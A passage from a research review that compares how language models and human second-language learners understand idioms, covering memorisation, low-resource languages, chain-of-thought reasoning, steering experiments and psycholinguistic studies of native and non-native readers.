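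If memorisation explained the whole difference, memorising every idiom in the test would cut GPT-4o's error rate by about a third, from about 5.5% to 3.6% in English and from 24% to 17% in Korean. Even this estimate may be too high, because memorised idioms may be easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues found signs that models more readily memorise idioms whose meanings they rate as easier to infer from the words.

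Memorisation also doesn't explain the differences between languages. GPT-4o did worse on the Korean, Arabic and Turkish idioms it could complete than on the English ones it couldn't. The questions may be harder in some languages, since each language's idioms and wrong options came from a different dictionary. GPT-4o may also have been trained on enough Korean to learn an idiom's wording but not enough to learn its meaning as reliably as in English.

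Context can make up for some missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues asked their questions again, this time adding example sentences, for about 3,700 idioms in each language except Arabic, for which they had no examples. The added sentences improved every model's accuracy, and Aya-Expanse gained most in Korean and Turkish, its two weakest languages.

They also found that context helped Qwen2.5-32B more with unmemorised idioms than with memorised ones. Some of that difference is unavoidable. In English, the model already got 93.4% of the memorised idioms right without context, so it could gain at most 6.6 points on them, compared with 22.4 points on the unmemorised ones. Still, people nearly always meet idioms in context, so gaps in a model's knowledge probably matter less in ordinary use than in tests of isolated idioms.

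### Languages with less text

Scarcity should matter most in languages with little digital text. Almheiri and colleagues divide MIDI's languages into three groups by how much text they have. The best models score highest overall in the middle group, but this is misleading because that group has few of the harder literal questions. Comparing scores on figurative questions alone is fairer.

The next table shows how often GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3 27B chose the figurative meaning when it was the right answer. The first column of scores is for the idiom alone, the second is for the idiom in a sentence or dialogue, and the third is for the idiom in that context plus its meaning in English.

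| Model and languages | Idiom alone | With context | With context and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high-resource | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.2, medium-resource | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.2, low-resource | 84.0% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B, high-resource | 96.4% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B, medium-resource | 86.9% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B, low-resource | 67.3% | 76.4% | 91.2% |

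Given only the idiom, both models did worse in languages with less text. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped less, from 98.8% in the high-resource languages to 92.5% in the low-resource ones. Scarcity therefore affects a weaker model more. Gemma-3 27B almost matched GPT-5.2 in the languages with the most text but was 17 points behind in those with the least.

Most of the gap between high- and low-resource languages disappeared when the models were given the idioms' meanings. With context but no meaning, Gemma-3 27B scored 20.5 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. With the meaning, the difference was 6.3 points. For GPT-5.2, the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.6. This suggests that the gap arose mainly because the models didn't know the idioms. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that understood little of the sentence or dialogue could still match the meaning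 to the right option.

Kim and colleagues' results for Chinese also suggest that exposure to a language matters. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, both from Chinese companies, scored 93.4% and 95.7% on Chinese idioms, ahead of GPT-4o's 91.4%. GPT-4o beat both models in English and German. The most likely reason is that the Chinese companies trained their models on a larger share of Chinese text. Qwen2.5-32B scored only 40.3% in Turkish, where GPT-4o scored 71.8%.

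None of these comparisons isolates the effect of idiom rarity. A model that has seen little Yoruba or Minangkabau will have trouble with ordinary sentences in those languages too, and neither study tested literal paraphrases of the idioms. A study could separate idiom rarity from unfamiliarity with the language by comparing common and rare idioms within a single low-resource language, each alongside a literal paraphrase. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) does part of this for a high-resource language by grouping idioms by their frequency in older text, but it tests translation rather than choosing a meaning.

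## Does understanding idioms take step-by-step reasoning?

Understanding common English idioms apparently doesn't take step-by-step reasoning. The models tested choose the right meaning about as often when they answer at once as when they write out their reasoning first. Reasoning can help more when a model doesn't know an idiom or has to decide whether a phrase is literal, but the measured gains are mostly small. Some training that teaches models to reason has also made them worse at idioms.

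### Recalling, inferring and choosing

Understanding an idiom can involve recall, inference, or choosing between readings. A model that has learned "kick the bucket" can recall that it means "die". A model that hasn't learned an idiom may be able to infer its meaning from the words or the context. For example, one Korean saying in MIDAS tells people to take a packed lunch even when going somewhere nearby, and someone who had never heard it could guess that it recommends thorough preparation. A model that knows both readings of an ambiguous idiom still has to choose the one that fits the sentence.

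A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Each new token can draw on everything the model has written so far, so it can work in stages. This should do little to help a model recall an idiom's meaning. Small models retrieve the figurative reading in their first few layers, before they have written anything, and writing more can't recover a meaning that a model never learned. A chain of thought looks more promising for inferring the meaning of an unfamiliar idiom, because the model can describe the literal scene and try out possible meanings. It also looks more promising for choosing between the literal and figurative readings, because the model can state both and check each against the sentence.

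### Picking a meaning from a list

Kim and colleagues tested how reasoning affects accuracy on their multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by recall or inference. They added "Think step by step before you answer", translated into the language of the question, to the prompt for Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy fell in English, German, Chinese and Arabic, and rose in Korean and Turkish. Giving the instruction in English worked better than translating it in every language except Chinese, but in English, German and Chinese the model did best without the instruction.

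The sharp fall in Arabic probably has little to do with idioms. When Qwen2.5 reasoned in Arabic and got the answer wrong, it often mixed in another language, such as Chinese, or refused to answer.

Kim and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ did better than any version of Qwen2.5 in all six languages when it used its built-in thinking. When they made it skip the thinking, it did worse than Qwen2.5 answering directly. They suggest that training a model to reason about mathematics and code can make it forget other things. If so, comparing QwQ with and without thinking exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, and Qwen2.5 answering directly is the fairer baseline.

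Other reasoning models did less well. DeepSeek made several by distillation, training existing models on reasoning text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B with the model DeepSeek made from it this way. The direct scores differ by up to seven points from those in the study's main results, so they are best compared only with one another.

| Language | Qwen2.5, direct answer | Qwen2.5, step by step | Distilled model, thinking skipped | Distilled model, thinking |
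|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| German | 74.9% | 69.8% | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| Chinese | 92.5% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Korean | 53.8% | 56.7% | 45.3% | 51.6% |
| Arabic | 69.8% | 48.5% | 64.9% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 47.5% | 52.5% | 33.3% | 40.5% |

Thinking added six or seven points to the distilled model's scores in Korean, Arabic and Turkish, but lifted it above the original Qwen2.5 only in Arabic. A distilled version of Llama-3.3 70B gained from thinking in all six languages but still trailed the original Llama in four. Reasoning training seems to have lowered these models' scores more than thinking raised them. QwQ may have avoided this because its developers relied on reinforcement learning instead of imitation, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

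The step-by-step instruction lowered Qwen2.5's score by only half a point in English and, in this set of results, made no difference in Chinese. In Korean, it raised Qwen2.5's score by three points but lowered Llama's by two. These results are therefore weak evidence about which languages the instruction helps.

### Working out an unfamiliar idiom

If a model uses its chain of thought to infer meanings, reasoning should help most with idioms it hasn't memorised, and more with transparent idioms than with opaque ones. Kim and colleagues looked for both patterns in Qwen2.5 and found neither, partly because the effect of reasoning varied so much between languages.

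Models may be able to infer an idiom's meaning without writing out their reasoning. Kim and colleagues had models rate how easily each idiom's meaning could be inferred from its words. On average, models gave higher ratings to the idioms they had answered correctly than to those they had missed. For GPT-4o in English, the averages were 2.69 and 2.09 out of 5. The researchers take this as a sign that models work out meanings from the individual words. But the models saw the correct meaning when they gave the ratings, and a model may rate an idiom's meaning as easier to infer because it already knows the idiom.

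Example sentences had a much larger effect than the instruction to reason. Adding a sentence containing the idiom raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 51.5% to 82.1% in Korean and from 37.3% to 69.2% in Turkish. The prompt told the model to reply with only an option number, so it presumably used the context with little or no written reasoning. Without an example sentence, the instruction to reason step by step added about three percentage points in Korean and five in Turkish.

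Kim and colleagues didn't examine reasoning and sentence context together. This gap is significant because a surrounding sentence gives a model something to reason about. An opaque idiom on its own offers very little, so a model that doesn't already know "kick the bucket" has no good way to work out that it means "die", however long it reasons.

### Deciding whether a phrase is literal

To study the choice between figurative and literal readings, Phelps and colleagues compared five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with their base models, four sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3 70B. In three of the four tests, the model labels a phrase as figurative or literal. These tests are DICE, MAGPIE and a set of English, Portuguese and Galician noun compounds from the 2022 SemEval competition. In the fourth, FLUTE, which is more about meaning, the model sees a sentence with an idiom and a correct or incorrect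 paraphrase, and decides whether one follows from the other.

The table gives each original model's score followed by the distilled model's. The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Size | FLUTE | SemEval | MAGPIE | DICE | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.849 → 0.577 | 0.458 → 0.533 | 0.430 → 0.516 | 0.366 → 0.499 | +0.006 |
| 7B | 0.921 → 0.812 | 0.737 → 0.585 | 0.786 → 0.626 | 0.710 → 0.462 | -0.167 |
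| 14B | 0.924 → 0.929 | 0.586 → 0.573 | 0.823 → 0.863 | 0.800 → 0.863 | +0.024 |
| 32B | 0.914 → 0.948 | 0.612 → 0.641 | 0.888 → 0.890 | 0.873 → 0.866 | +0.017 |
| 70B | 0.921 → 0.947 | 0.658 → 0.628 | 0.778 → 0.873 | 0.816 → 0.857 | +0.035 |

The mean changes come from Phelps and colleagues. Calculating them from the individual scores gives slightly smaller gains for the 32B and 70B models, about 0.015 and 0.033.

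The three larger models improved a little on average, but not on the same tests. Most of the 70B model's gain came from MAGPIE, where the original Llama had done worse than a Qwen model a fifth of its size. The 32B model improved on FLUTE and SemEval but hardly changed on MAGPIE and DICE. The best DICE score in the study, 0.873, came from the original Qwen2.5-32B, which had no reasoning training.

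Kim and colleagues also tested the 32B and 70B distilled models, which scored about two points below the originals on English idiom meanings. Their gains on FLUTE are therefore unlikely to come from knowing more idioms. Reasoning may instead help them compare two sentences carefully.

The average for the 1.5B model is misleading. On an evenly split test such as DICE, random guessing gets an F1 of about 0.5, and giving the same label every time gets about 0.33. The original model's 0.366 suggests that it gave nearly every sentence the same label, and the distilled model's 0.499 looks like guessing, so F1 improved even though neither model could do the task.

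### What mathematics training did to the small models

The 7B model's training history explains its large drop better than the idea that reasoning harms small models. Before the 1.5B and 7B models learned to reason from text generated by DeepSeek-R1, they were trained on about a trillion extra tokens of mathematics, and the larger models were not.

Phelps and colleagues also tested the mathematics versions. The 7B model's average score over the four tests fell from 0.79 to 0.52 after the mathematics training, then rose to 0.62 after the reasoning training. On FLUTE, it fell from 0.921 to 0.691, then rose to 0.812. So the mathematics training caused the overall drop, which the reasoning training partly reversed.

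The exception is DICE, where the 7B model's score fell from 0.710 to 0.507 after the mathematics training and to 0.462 after the reasoning training, which is no better than guessing. The study can't show whether reasoning would help a 7B model that hadn't had the mathematics training.

The original models' scores are also somewhat uncertain, because these models may have reasoned too. The prompt asked for a label, but GPT-4o extracted the label from answers in other forms, so an original model that reasoned first could still get credit. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that such reasoning is common. When they told 29 open models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

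A model asked to answer directly may still reason first, which can make the measured benefit of a chain of thought much smaller. The most accurate of the 36 models that Ariel and colleagues tested scored 2.7 points higher with a chain of thought than when asked to answer directly, and 16 points higher than when it had no chance to reason. Their tests weren't about idioms, but the same problem could hide some of the benefit of reasoning in Phelps and colleagues' comparison.

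### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Three researchers in Phelps and colleagues' study read 300 chains of thought from the distilled models, half of which had led to the correct label. They rated each chain from 0 to 3 on "understanding", which was whether it included an accurate definition of the idiom, and on "reasoning", which was whether it connected the phrase to its context sensibly.

The larger models usually defined the idiom accurately, even when they chose the wrong label. The quality of their reasoning differed more between right and wrong answers. The 7B model reasoned almost as well as the larger models when it was right and about as badly as the 1.5B model when it was wrong. The smallest model often gave a false definition or didn't recognise the phrase, and most of its correct answers were due to chance.

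Phelps and colleagues conclude that even their largest models struggle to use context to determine an expression's meaning. The finding that these models know the idioms is convincing. The link between bad reasoning and wrong answers is weaker evidence, because a chain of thought that ends in the wrong label tends to look badly reasoned. Many of the larger models' supposed errors were also defensible answers to ambiguous or mislabelled sentences. Phelps and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect what determined the answer.

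Longer reasoning chains weren't more accurate. For the three larger models, the correlation between length and correctness on MAGPIE and DICE was between -0.12 and -0.18, so longer chains had slightly more errors. The strongest correlation was -0.31, for the 70B model on FLUTE, where length accounted for only about 11% of the variation. Some of the other correlations were close to zero or positive. Models probably write more about sentences that are difficult for them, so a negative correlation doesn't mean that longer reasoning causes mistakes.

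### Supplying the meaning

Telling the model what an idiom means removes the need to recall it. Phelps and colleagues had the 32B distilled model write a definition of every idiom in FLUTE and DICE, then added these definitions to the prompts for the three smaller distilled models. On FLUTE, the 1.5B model improved from 0.577 to 0.663 and the 7B model from 0.812 to 0.864. The 14B model, which already knew most of the idioms, didn't benefit.

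On DICE, the definitions made no significant difference to any of the three models. We would expect this if the difficulty lies in choosing between the literal and figurative readings, since someone who knows that "play with fire" means taking risks still has to notice whether the sentence is about a campfire. But the 1.5B and 7B models were already guessing on DICE without the definitions, so they may have been unable to do the task for other reasons. The 14B result is more informative because that model could do the task but didn't improve significantly with the definitions.

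Almheiri and colleagues treat one version of MIDI as a test of reasoning. That version supplies both a context and an English meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% right on it, and GPT-5.2 got 96.4%.

These scores are weak evidence about reasoning. Every question in this version uses the idiom figuratively, so a model can ignore the context and match the supplied meaning to an option. A better test would supply the meaning but use the phrase literally in half the questions. Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out literal readings.

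The open models' results are hard to interpret because the test set-up clearly had a large effect on some of them. Qwen-3 4B scored 44.3% on this test in the languages with the most text, yet about 98% on the same task in another part of the study. The 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.7% on this test, while Llama-3.3 70B, the model it came from, scored 85.2%. The distilled model may have had trouble with the format, since a capable model should do much better than 55% when it has been told the answer in English. The gap may therefore be weaker evidence against reasoning training than it seems.

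### Steering a model towards reasoning

Almheiri and colleagues also tried to make two small models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B, rely more on reasoning or more on memory by changing their internal numbers directly. They ran each model on one set of prompts that call for reasoning and another that call for memory. At each layer ℓ, they averaged the model's internal state *h* over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

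$$r_{\ell} = \bar{h}_{\ell,\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\ell,\,\text{memory}}$$

The bars mark averages, and *r* is a direction from memory towards reasoning. While the model answered questions about idioms, the researchers added a tenth of *r* to its state at one layer to push it towards reasoning, or subtracted the same amount to push it towards memory. They took the prompts from either MIDI or MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and problem-solving.

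Average accuracy rose by 0.36 to 0.78 percentage points. Pushing both models towards memory helped slightly more than pushing them towards reasoning, with both sources of prompts. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that models recall the possible meanings from memory and then use reasoning to choose among them, so the two can't be fully separated.

Chance could account for much of the improvement from steering. The researchers tried 15 layers in Llama and 17 in Qwen, and reported the best one separately for each language, task, source of prompts and direction. Most languages have about a hundred idioms, so a gain of half a point is one extra correct answer at most. Any small disturbance will change a few answers for better or worse, and the best of 15 layers will usually show a gain. Steering in opposite directions helped in both cases, which is also suspicious. At the worst layers, steering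 lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on average, about as much as it raised accuracy at the best ones. Steering in random directions and choosing the best layer in the same way would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Switching reasoning on and off

The comparison between original and distilled models mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of extra training. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, avoided this by testing the same models with thinking switched on and off. Their tests didn't include a set of idioms, but one of them, Fig-QA, covers newly invented figurative comparisons. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Fig-QA by 10.7 points, and accuracy rose significantly at every size of Qwen3 from 4B to 32B. A model can't recall the meaning of a newly invented comparison, so these gains are some of the best evidence that reasoning helps a model infer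 figurative meaning.

Thinking had the opposite effect on some everyday inferences. People who hear "some students passed" usually conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be literally true if they all had. With thinking on, 30 of 40 open models were less likely to draw this kind of conclusion from "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 also became less likely to draw it when it reasoned more, while results for other commercial models were mixed.

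Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 36% of the time before reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning and 1% after it finished. The model seems to have considered the usual interpretation and then rejected it.

If idioms behaved the same way, longer reasoning would weaken models' bias towards figurative readings. They would get better at recognising literal uses of "kick the bucket" and perhaps worse at recognising figurative ones. Whether this happens can't be determined from Phelps and colleagues' scores, which average over literal and figurative uses. The comparison with "some" is also loose, because "not all" adds to the literal meaning of "some", whereas the figurative meaning of "kick the bucket" replaces the literal one.

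Gemini 2.5 Pro's results give a reason to doubt that step-by-step reasoning helps. The model missed about half of the literal uses in Almheiri and colleagues' main test, although it must have done at least some reasoning, since Kou and colleagues note that its thinking can't be switched off. It may not have reasoned for long, though. Users can set how much thinking Gemini does, with a minimum of 128 tokens, so running the literal questions at several settings would show whether more reasoning helps.

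## Do models have the same trouble with idioms as second-language learners?

Models share only some of second-language learners' trouble with idioms. Both do worse on idioms they don't know, and both seem to do better when an idiom's words hint at its meaning, though the evidence for this in models is weak. But learners tend towards an idiom's literal reading, while the strongest models tested lean towards the figurative one, as native speakers do when they see an idiom without context.

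### How native speakers read idioms

In a literal-first account of idioms, readers work out the literal meaning, compare it with the context and look for another meaning only if the literal one doesn't fit. Some of the best-known support came from Clark and Lucy's 1975 study of indirect requests such as "Can you pass the salt?" People took longer to understand these requests than literal sentences, as if they had an extra step, but they read the sentences without any context. *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation* (Gibbs, 1980) reports that when a story led up to the request, people took longer to understand the literal sentences than the requests.

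Bobrow and Bell proposed in 1973 that people have separate modes for reading idioms literally and figuratively. According to Feldman, they found that context could prime either mode, which doesn't show that the literal reading normally comes first.

Gibbs argued that readers can go straight to the figurative meaning, a view called direct access. In the main experiment, 48 students read sentences such as "He's singing a different tune", either alone or at the end of a short story. They then judged whether a second sentence was a correct paraphrase. In the literal version, the story was about a singer on the radio and the paraphrase was "He's not singing the same song". In the figurative version, the story was about a president's campaign promise and the paraphrase was "He has now changed his mind".

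| | Figurative paraphrase | Literal paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge, with a story | 1.8 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Time to judge, without a story | 1.9 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Wrongly rejected, with a story | 5% | 8% |
| Wrongly rejected, without a story | 15% | 51% |

The literal paraphrases took about 0.7 seconds longer to judge, with or without a story. They should have been at least as quick if readers always worked out the literal meaning first.

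Gibbs then had other students listen to the stories and recall the last lines a day later. They recalled 61% of the idioms used literally but 43% of those used figuratively, although they remembered plain paraphrases of both uses equally well (about 40%). Gibbs suggests that people who hear a literal use think of the usual meaning first and then have to revise it, and that this extra effort makes the sentence memorable.

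Speed alone can't show that readers skip the literal meaning, because they could work out both meanings at once and finish the figurative one sooner. According to Feldman, *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions* (Swinney and Cutler, 1979) holds that readers process both meanings in this way. In that study, people judged whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases, and they accepted idioms faster than matched ordinary phrases. Readers can do this task by recognising the phrase, so the result is weaker evidence about meaning than Gibbs's experiment.

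In hybrid accounts, both the literal and the figurative reading play a role. In one by Cacciari and Tabossi (1988), readers process the words literally until a key word reveals the idiom and activates its figurative meaning. Feldman reports that Cacciari and Tabossi's participants responded faster to idioms than to control phrases, but only when the key word came before the end of the phrase.

Libben and Titone (2008), in *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing*, support another hybrid account, in which people retrieve the meanings of familiar idioms directly and analyse the words of unfamiliar ones. They collected ratings of 219 English idioms and found that decomposability affected how sure people were of an idiom's meaning only for the least familiar idioms. Ratings are indirect evidence about what happens during reading, but the division between retrieving and analysing helps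 to explain many of the differences between native speakers and learners.

Small language models also combine the figurative and literal readings of an idiom. They retrieve the figurative reading in their early layers while keeping the literal one available. The resemblance is loose, because a model does the same amount of processing whether or not a phrase is an idiom.

### When an idiom is easier than plain words

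Some studies of people compare how they read an idiom and a literal paraphrase in the same sentence, which few studies of models do. Carrol and Littlemore (2020), in *Resolving figurative expressions during reading*, tracked the eye movements of 51 native English speakers, using 20 familiar English idioms and 40 idioms translated from Bulgarian, German and Chinese. For each idiom, a reader saw either the idiom itself or a paraphrase of similar length. One sentence said that new parents were "over the moon" or "extremely happy", and another said that an irritable father "has hair on his teeth", a German idiom, or "is very easily annoyed".

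Readers spent an average of 443 milliseconds on the familiar idioms and 536 on their paraphrases, even though the paraphrases contained more common words. They spent longer on the translated idioms than on their paraphrases, an average of 1,037 milliseconds compared with 762. Readers also looked back more often at the words just before a translated idiom.

Native speakers, then, don't find figurative wording hard in itself. They find familiar idioms slightly easier than plain words and unfamiliar ones considerably harder. If the same were true of language models, a strong model should handle "over the moon" at least as well as "extremely happy". The clearest test of this in a model found the opposite, but it used GPT-2, which probably knew far fewer idioms than recent models do.

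### Why learners lean towards the literal

Learners have usually met an idiom's words many times in their ordinary senses before they meet the idiom. Cieślicka therefore proposed the literal salience model in 2006, in which the literal meaning comes to mind first for learners, even when they know the idiom well and the context is figurative. Cieślicka tested the model with Polish learners of English using priming, a method in which people hear a sentence containing an idiom and then decide whether a string of letters is a real word. If they respond faster to a word related to one reading of the idiom, that reading must have been active. In Feldman's summary, the literal meanings produced more priming than the figurative ones.

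Abel's 2003 model leaves learners more room to improve. A learner who meets an idiom often enough can store it as a unit, as native speakers do, and no longer has to start from the literal meaning. Liontas proposed in 2002 that learners guess a meaning, starting with the literal one, and revise it if it doesn't fit the context. Feldman compared the three models with 17 other studies and favours Abel's, although reaction-time experiments tended to support Cieślicka's. Many of those experiments gave learners little or no context, which Feldman notes may push them towards the literal reading.

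In all three models, learners often start from the literal meaning of an idiom they don't know. The models differ on whether learners ever stop doing so once they know the idiom.

### Recognising an idiom's meaning

Carrol, Littlemore and Dowens (2018), in *Of False Friends and Familiar Foes*, compared 31 native English speakers with two groups of learners: 25 students and researchers with various first languages at a British university, and 34 Chinese students at a British university's campus in China. Everyone rated how familiar and transparent each phrase was, then chose its meaning from four options. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

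| Type of idiom | Native speakers | Learners in Britain | Chinese learners in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar English idioms | 88% | 73% | 47% |
| Bulgarian and German idioms, translated into English | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| Chinese idioms, translated into English | 43% | 39% | 63% |

The two groups of learners differed in their exposure to English and their vocabulary as well as their first languages. Those in Britain had lived there for years and averaged 21.9 out of 30 on a vocabulary test. The Chinese learners had spent an average of less than four months in an English-speaking country and scored 14.7. The gap between 73% and 47% on English idioms therefore can't be attributed to Chinese speakers having particular trouble with them.

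Native speakers did no better than learners on the Bulgarian and German idioms, which participants were unlikely to know, and scored only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing. Their advantage on English idioms therefore seems to come mainly from having learned those idioms rather than from any special skill at interpreting figurative phrases. Familiarity best predicted correct answers for the English idioms, while transparency did so for the Bulgarian and German ones.

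This test can't show whether learners lean towards literal readings, because Carrol and colleagues deliberately left literal meanings out of the options. All the participants knew the phrases were figurative, so they could have ruled out literal meanings. For "sitting on the fence", the wrong options were being in a risky situation, being relaxed and carefree, and being on the outskirts of a situation.

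### A hundred difficult idioms

A later study made the task harder by asking people to write down what each idiom meant. The researchers took 100 English idioms from dictionaries and textbooks, choosing ones likely to be hard even for advanced learners. They tested 94 Canadian university students whose first language was English and 88 Austrian students of English whose first language was German. Each person saw about a third of the idioms, without any context, and said whether they knew each one, then wrote its meaning or a guess. Raters scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and the table shows the average scores as percentages.

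| | Native speakers | German-speaking learners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of idioms they said they knew | 47% | 26% |
| Score on idioms they said they knew | 72% | 37% |
| Score on idioms they said they didn't know | 20% | 13% |

Across all the idioms, the scores work out to about 44% for native speakers and 19% for learners. Native speakers are an imperfect standard for models to match, because they didn't know half of these idioms and often gave wrong or incomplete explanations of the ones they claimed to know.

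In both groups, people scored higher on idioms they said they knew and on more transparent idioms. The researchers also tested whether frequency predicted scores, using estimates of how often each idiom occurred figuratively in 36 billion words of web text. Including frequency slightly improved the statistical model of the native speakers' scores but not the model of the learners' scores. Even for native speakers, the effect of frequency was tiny and not statistically significant, so the difference between the groups is weak evidence that frequency matters only to native speakers.

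The groups differed most clearly in the effect of cross-language overlap, which is how closely an idiom matches one in the learner's first language. Overlap helped predict only the learners' scores, and its largest effect was to lower them. Five of the English idioms were false friends, which closely resemble German idioms with different meanings. For example, "over the hill" means past one's prime, while the German *über den Berg* (literally "over the mountain") means that the worst is over. Learners averaged 5% on the false friends, and only 3% when they said they knew the idiom. Many explained "over the hill" as having got through an illness or some other difficulty.

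A few Canadian students gave the same wrong answer for "over the hill", presumably because getting over a hill is a natural image for overcoming hardship. Some of the learners' errors may therefore have come from the image rather than from German.

Learners did no better than average on the 15 idioms whose German equivalents use similar words and the same underlying image. For instance, they did poorly on "throw the baby out with the bathwater", although German has a very close equivalent. The researchers suggest that the learners may not have known the German idioms well either, but they didn't test this. Learners did significantly better than average on idioms whose German equivalents aren't metaphors, but there were only five of these, and three accounted for most of the effect.

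### Exposure

Models have read far more than any learner. Suppose a learner takes in 20,000 words of English a day for 15 years, or about 110 million words. An idiom that occurs once per 10 million words would come up about 11 times for the learner and about 300,000 times in OLMo 2's training text.

People also seem to learn idioms from fewer encounters than models do. Carrol and colleagues cite an experiment in which children as young as eight recalled idioms better than new, non-figurative phrases after hearing them once. The comparison isn't exact, since recalling a phrase is easier than learning its meaning. But a learner can ask what a phrase means, see who says it and notice how other people react, while a model trained on text lacks most of that help.

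So when a learner and a model both fail on a common English idiom, the causes probably differ. The learner may never have met the idiom, but the model's training data very likely included it. Even a billion words of text in a low-resource language would contain an equally common idiom about 100 times, which is more often than our imaginary learner would meet the English one in 15 years.

In the study of 100 difficult idioms, people's reports of what they knew predicted their scores much better than frequency did. The pattern is similar for models, though the measures differ. Frequency had no consistent relationship with accuracy for most models tested on DICE, but all four models tested by Kim and colleagues did better on idioms whose last word they could supply.

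The effect of knowing an idiom looks much larger in people than in models. Native speakers scored 52 points higher on idioms they said they knew than on the others, and learners scored 24 points higher. For the models, the difference between memorised and other idioms was 4 to 16 points. Most of this contrast could come from the tests, because the people had to explain each idiom while the models chose an answer from a list.

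### Transparency, and who judges it

If learners depend on analysing an idiom's words, they should find transparent idioms easier. So should a model that tries to infer the meanings of idioms it doesn't know. The evidence for models comes from the compositionality ratings in MIDAS. Kim and colleagues collected these ratings from the tested models themselves, after showing them the correct meanings.

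The next table compares each model's average ratings, out of 5, for idioms that it had answered correctly and incorrectly in the multiple-choice test.

| Model | English, right / wrong | Arabic, right / wrong | Turkish, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.40 / 1.68 | 2.52 / 1.75 | 1.78 / 1.53 |
| GPT-4o | 2.69 / 2.09 | 3.17 / 2.78 | 2.20 / 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.87 / 2.29 | 2.72 / 2.38 | 2.48 / 2.19 |
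| Aya-Expanse-32B | 3.00 / 2.65 | 3.56 / 3.25 | 3.12 / 3.07 |

In all six languages, the idioms that each model got right had higher average ratings than the ones it got wrong, and every difference was statistically significant. The differences ranged from 0.05 points for Aya-Expanse in Turkish to 0.77 for Qwen2.5 in Arabic.

Kim and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that models work out meanings from the words, but research on people suggests another explanation. Keysar and Bly taught some people the true meanings of forgotten English idioms, such as "the goose hangs high", and taught others the opposite meanings. Both groups came to see the meaning they had learned as more transparent. So once people know what an idiom means, they can usually find a reason for that meaning.

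Carrol and colleagues observed the same thing in an experiment very similar to the MIDAS test. After people chose a meaning, the researchers told them the right one and asked how clearly it connected with the words. People who had chosen correctly tended to see a clearer connection than they had expected, while those who had been wrong about a translated idiom usually saw less of one. *Processing figurative language* (Alkhammash, 2022) used similar materials with 123 people, including 54 Arabic-speaking students in Saudi Arabia, and again found that a correct guess raised these ratings more than a wrong one.

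A model may likewise give an idiom a high rating because it already knows the meaning, in which case the rating doesn't explain its correct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from a source other than the tested models would be better. Ratings from people who didn't yet know the idioms would be best, because they would measure how easily someone can guess an idiom's meaning before learning it.

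The study of 100 difficult idioms took its transparency ratings from GPT-4o rather than from the people it tested. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each idiom from 1 to 5 without giving it the meaning. For idioms rated one standard deviation higher, native speakers scored about 7 points higher and learners about 4 points higher. GPT-4o's ratings therefore help predict which idioms people find easy, and they may do so better for native speakers than for learners.

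That result is unexpected if learners depend more than native speakers on analysing the words. The researchers suggest that the idioms were so hard that native speakers also had to analyse them, and did so more successfully. They also suspect that GPT-4o's ratings reflect native usage. GPT-4o probably knew most of these idioms already, so its ratings have some of the same problem as the ratings in MIDAS.

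### Guessing from context

Carrol and Littlemore ran a second experiment to test whether context helps people understand idioms they have never seen. They had 64 native speakers read the familiar English idioms and the translated ones after either an informative sentence or a neutral one. Before the sentence about hair on a father's teeth, for example, some people read that he had always been short-tempered, while others read only that the listener had never really got to know him. About ten minutes later, everyone chose each idiom's meaning from four options.

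For the translated idioms, people who had read the idiom after an informative sentence chose correctly 50% of the time, and those who had read it after a neutral sentence did so 56% of the time. People who had read a literal paraphrase instead of the idiom scored 40% and 43%, respectively. Reading the idiom in a sentence helped, but a more informative sentence before it didn't help further. Carrol and Littlemore conclude that context may help readers select a sense they already know but not generate a new one.

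Models appear to do much better with example sentences, which raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on Kim and colleagues' Korean questions by about 30 points. If Carrol and Littlemore's conclusion also applied to models, so large a gain would mean that Qwen2.5 had already partly learned many of the idioms and needed the sentence only to identify the right meaning. That is possible, since an idiom may have appeared in a model's training data without the model learning its meaning reliably.

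But the two experiments differ in ways that could produce most of the contrast. The model had the sentence in front of it when it answered, while the people had to remember what they had read among 100 short passages. The informative sentences were also only moderately predictive of what came next. Other people had rated them 3.8 out of 5 on this, compared with 2.8 for the neutral ones. The second sentence, which was the same in both versions, also often contained a clue of its own, such as a warning to "watch what you say".

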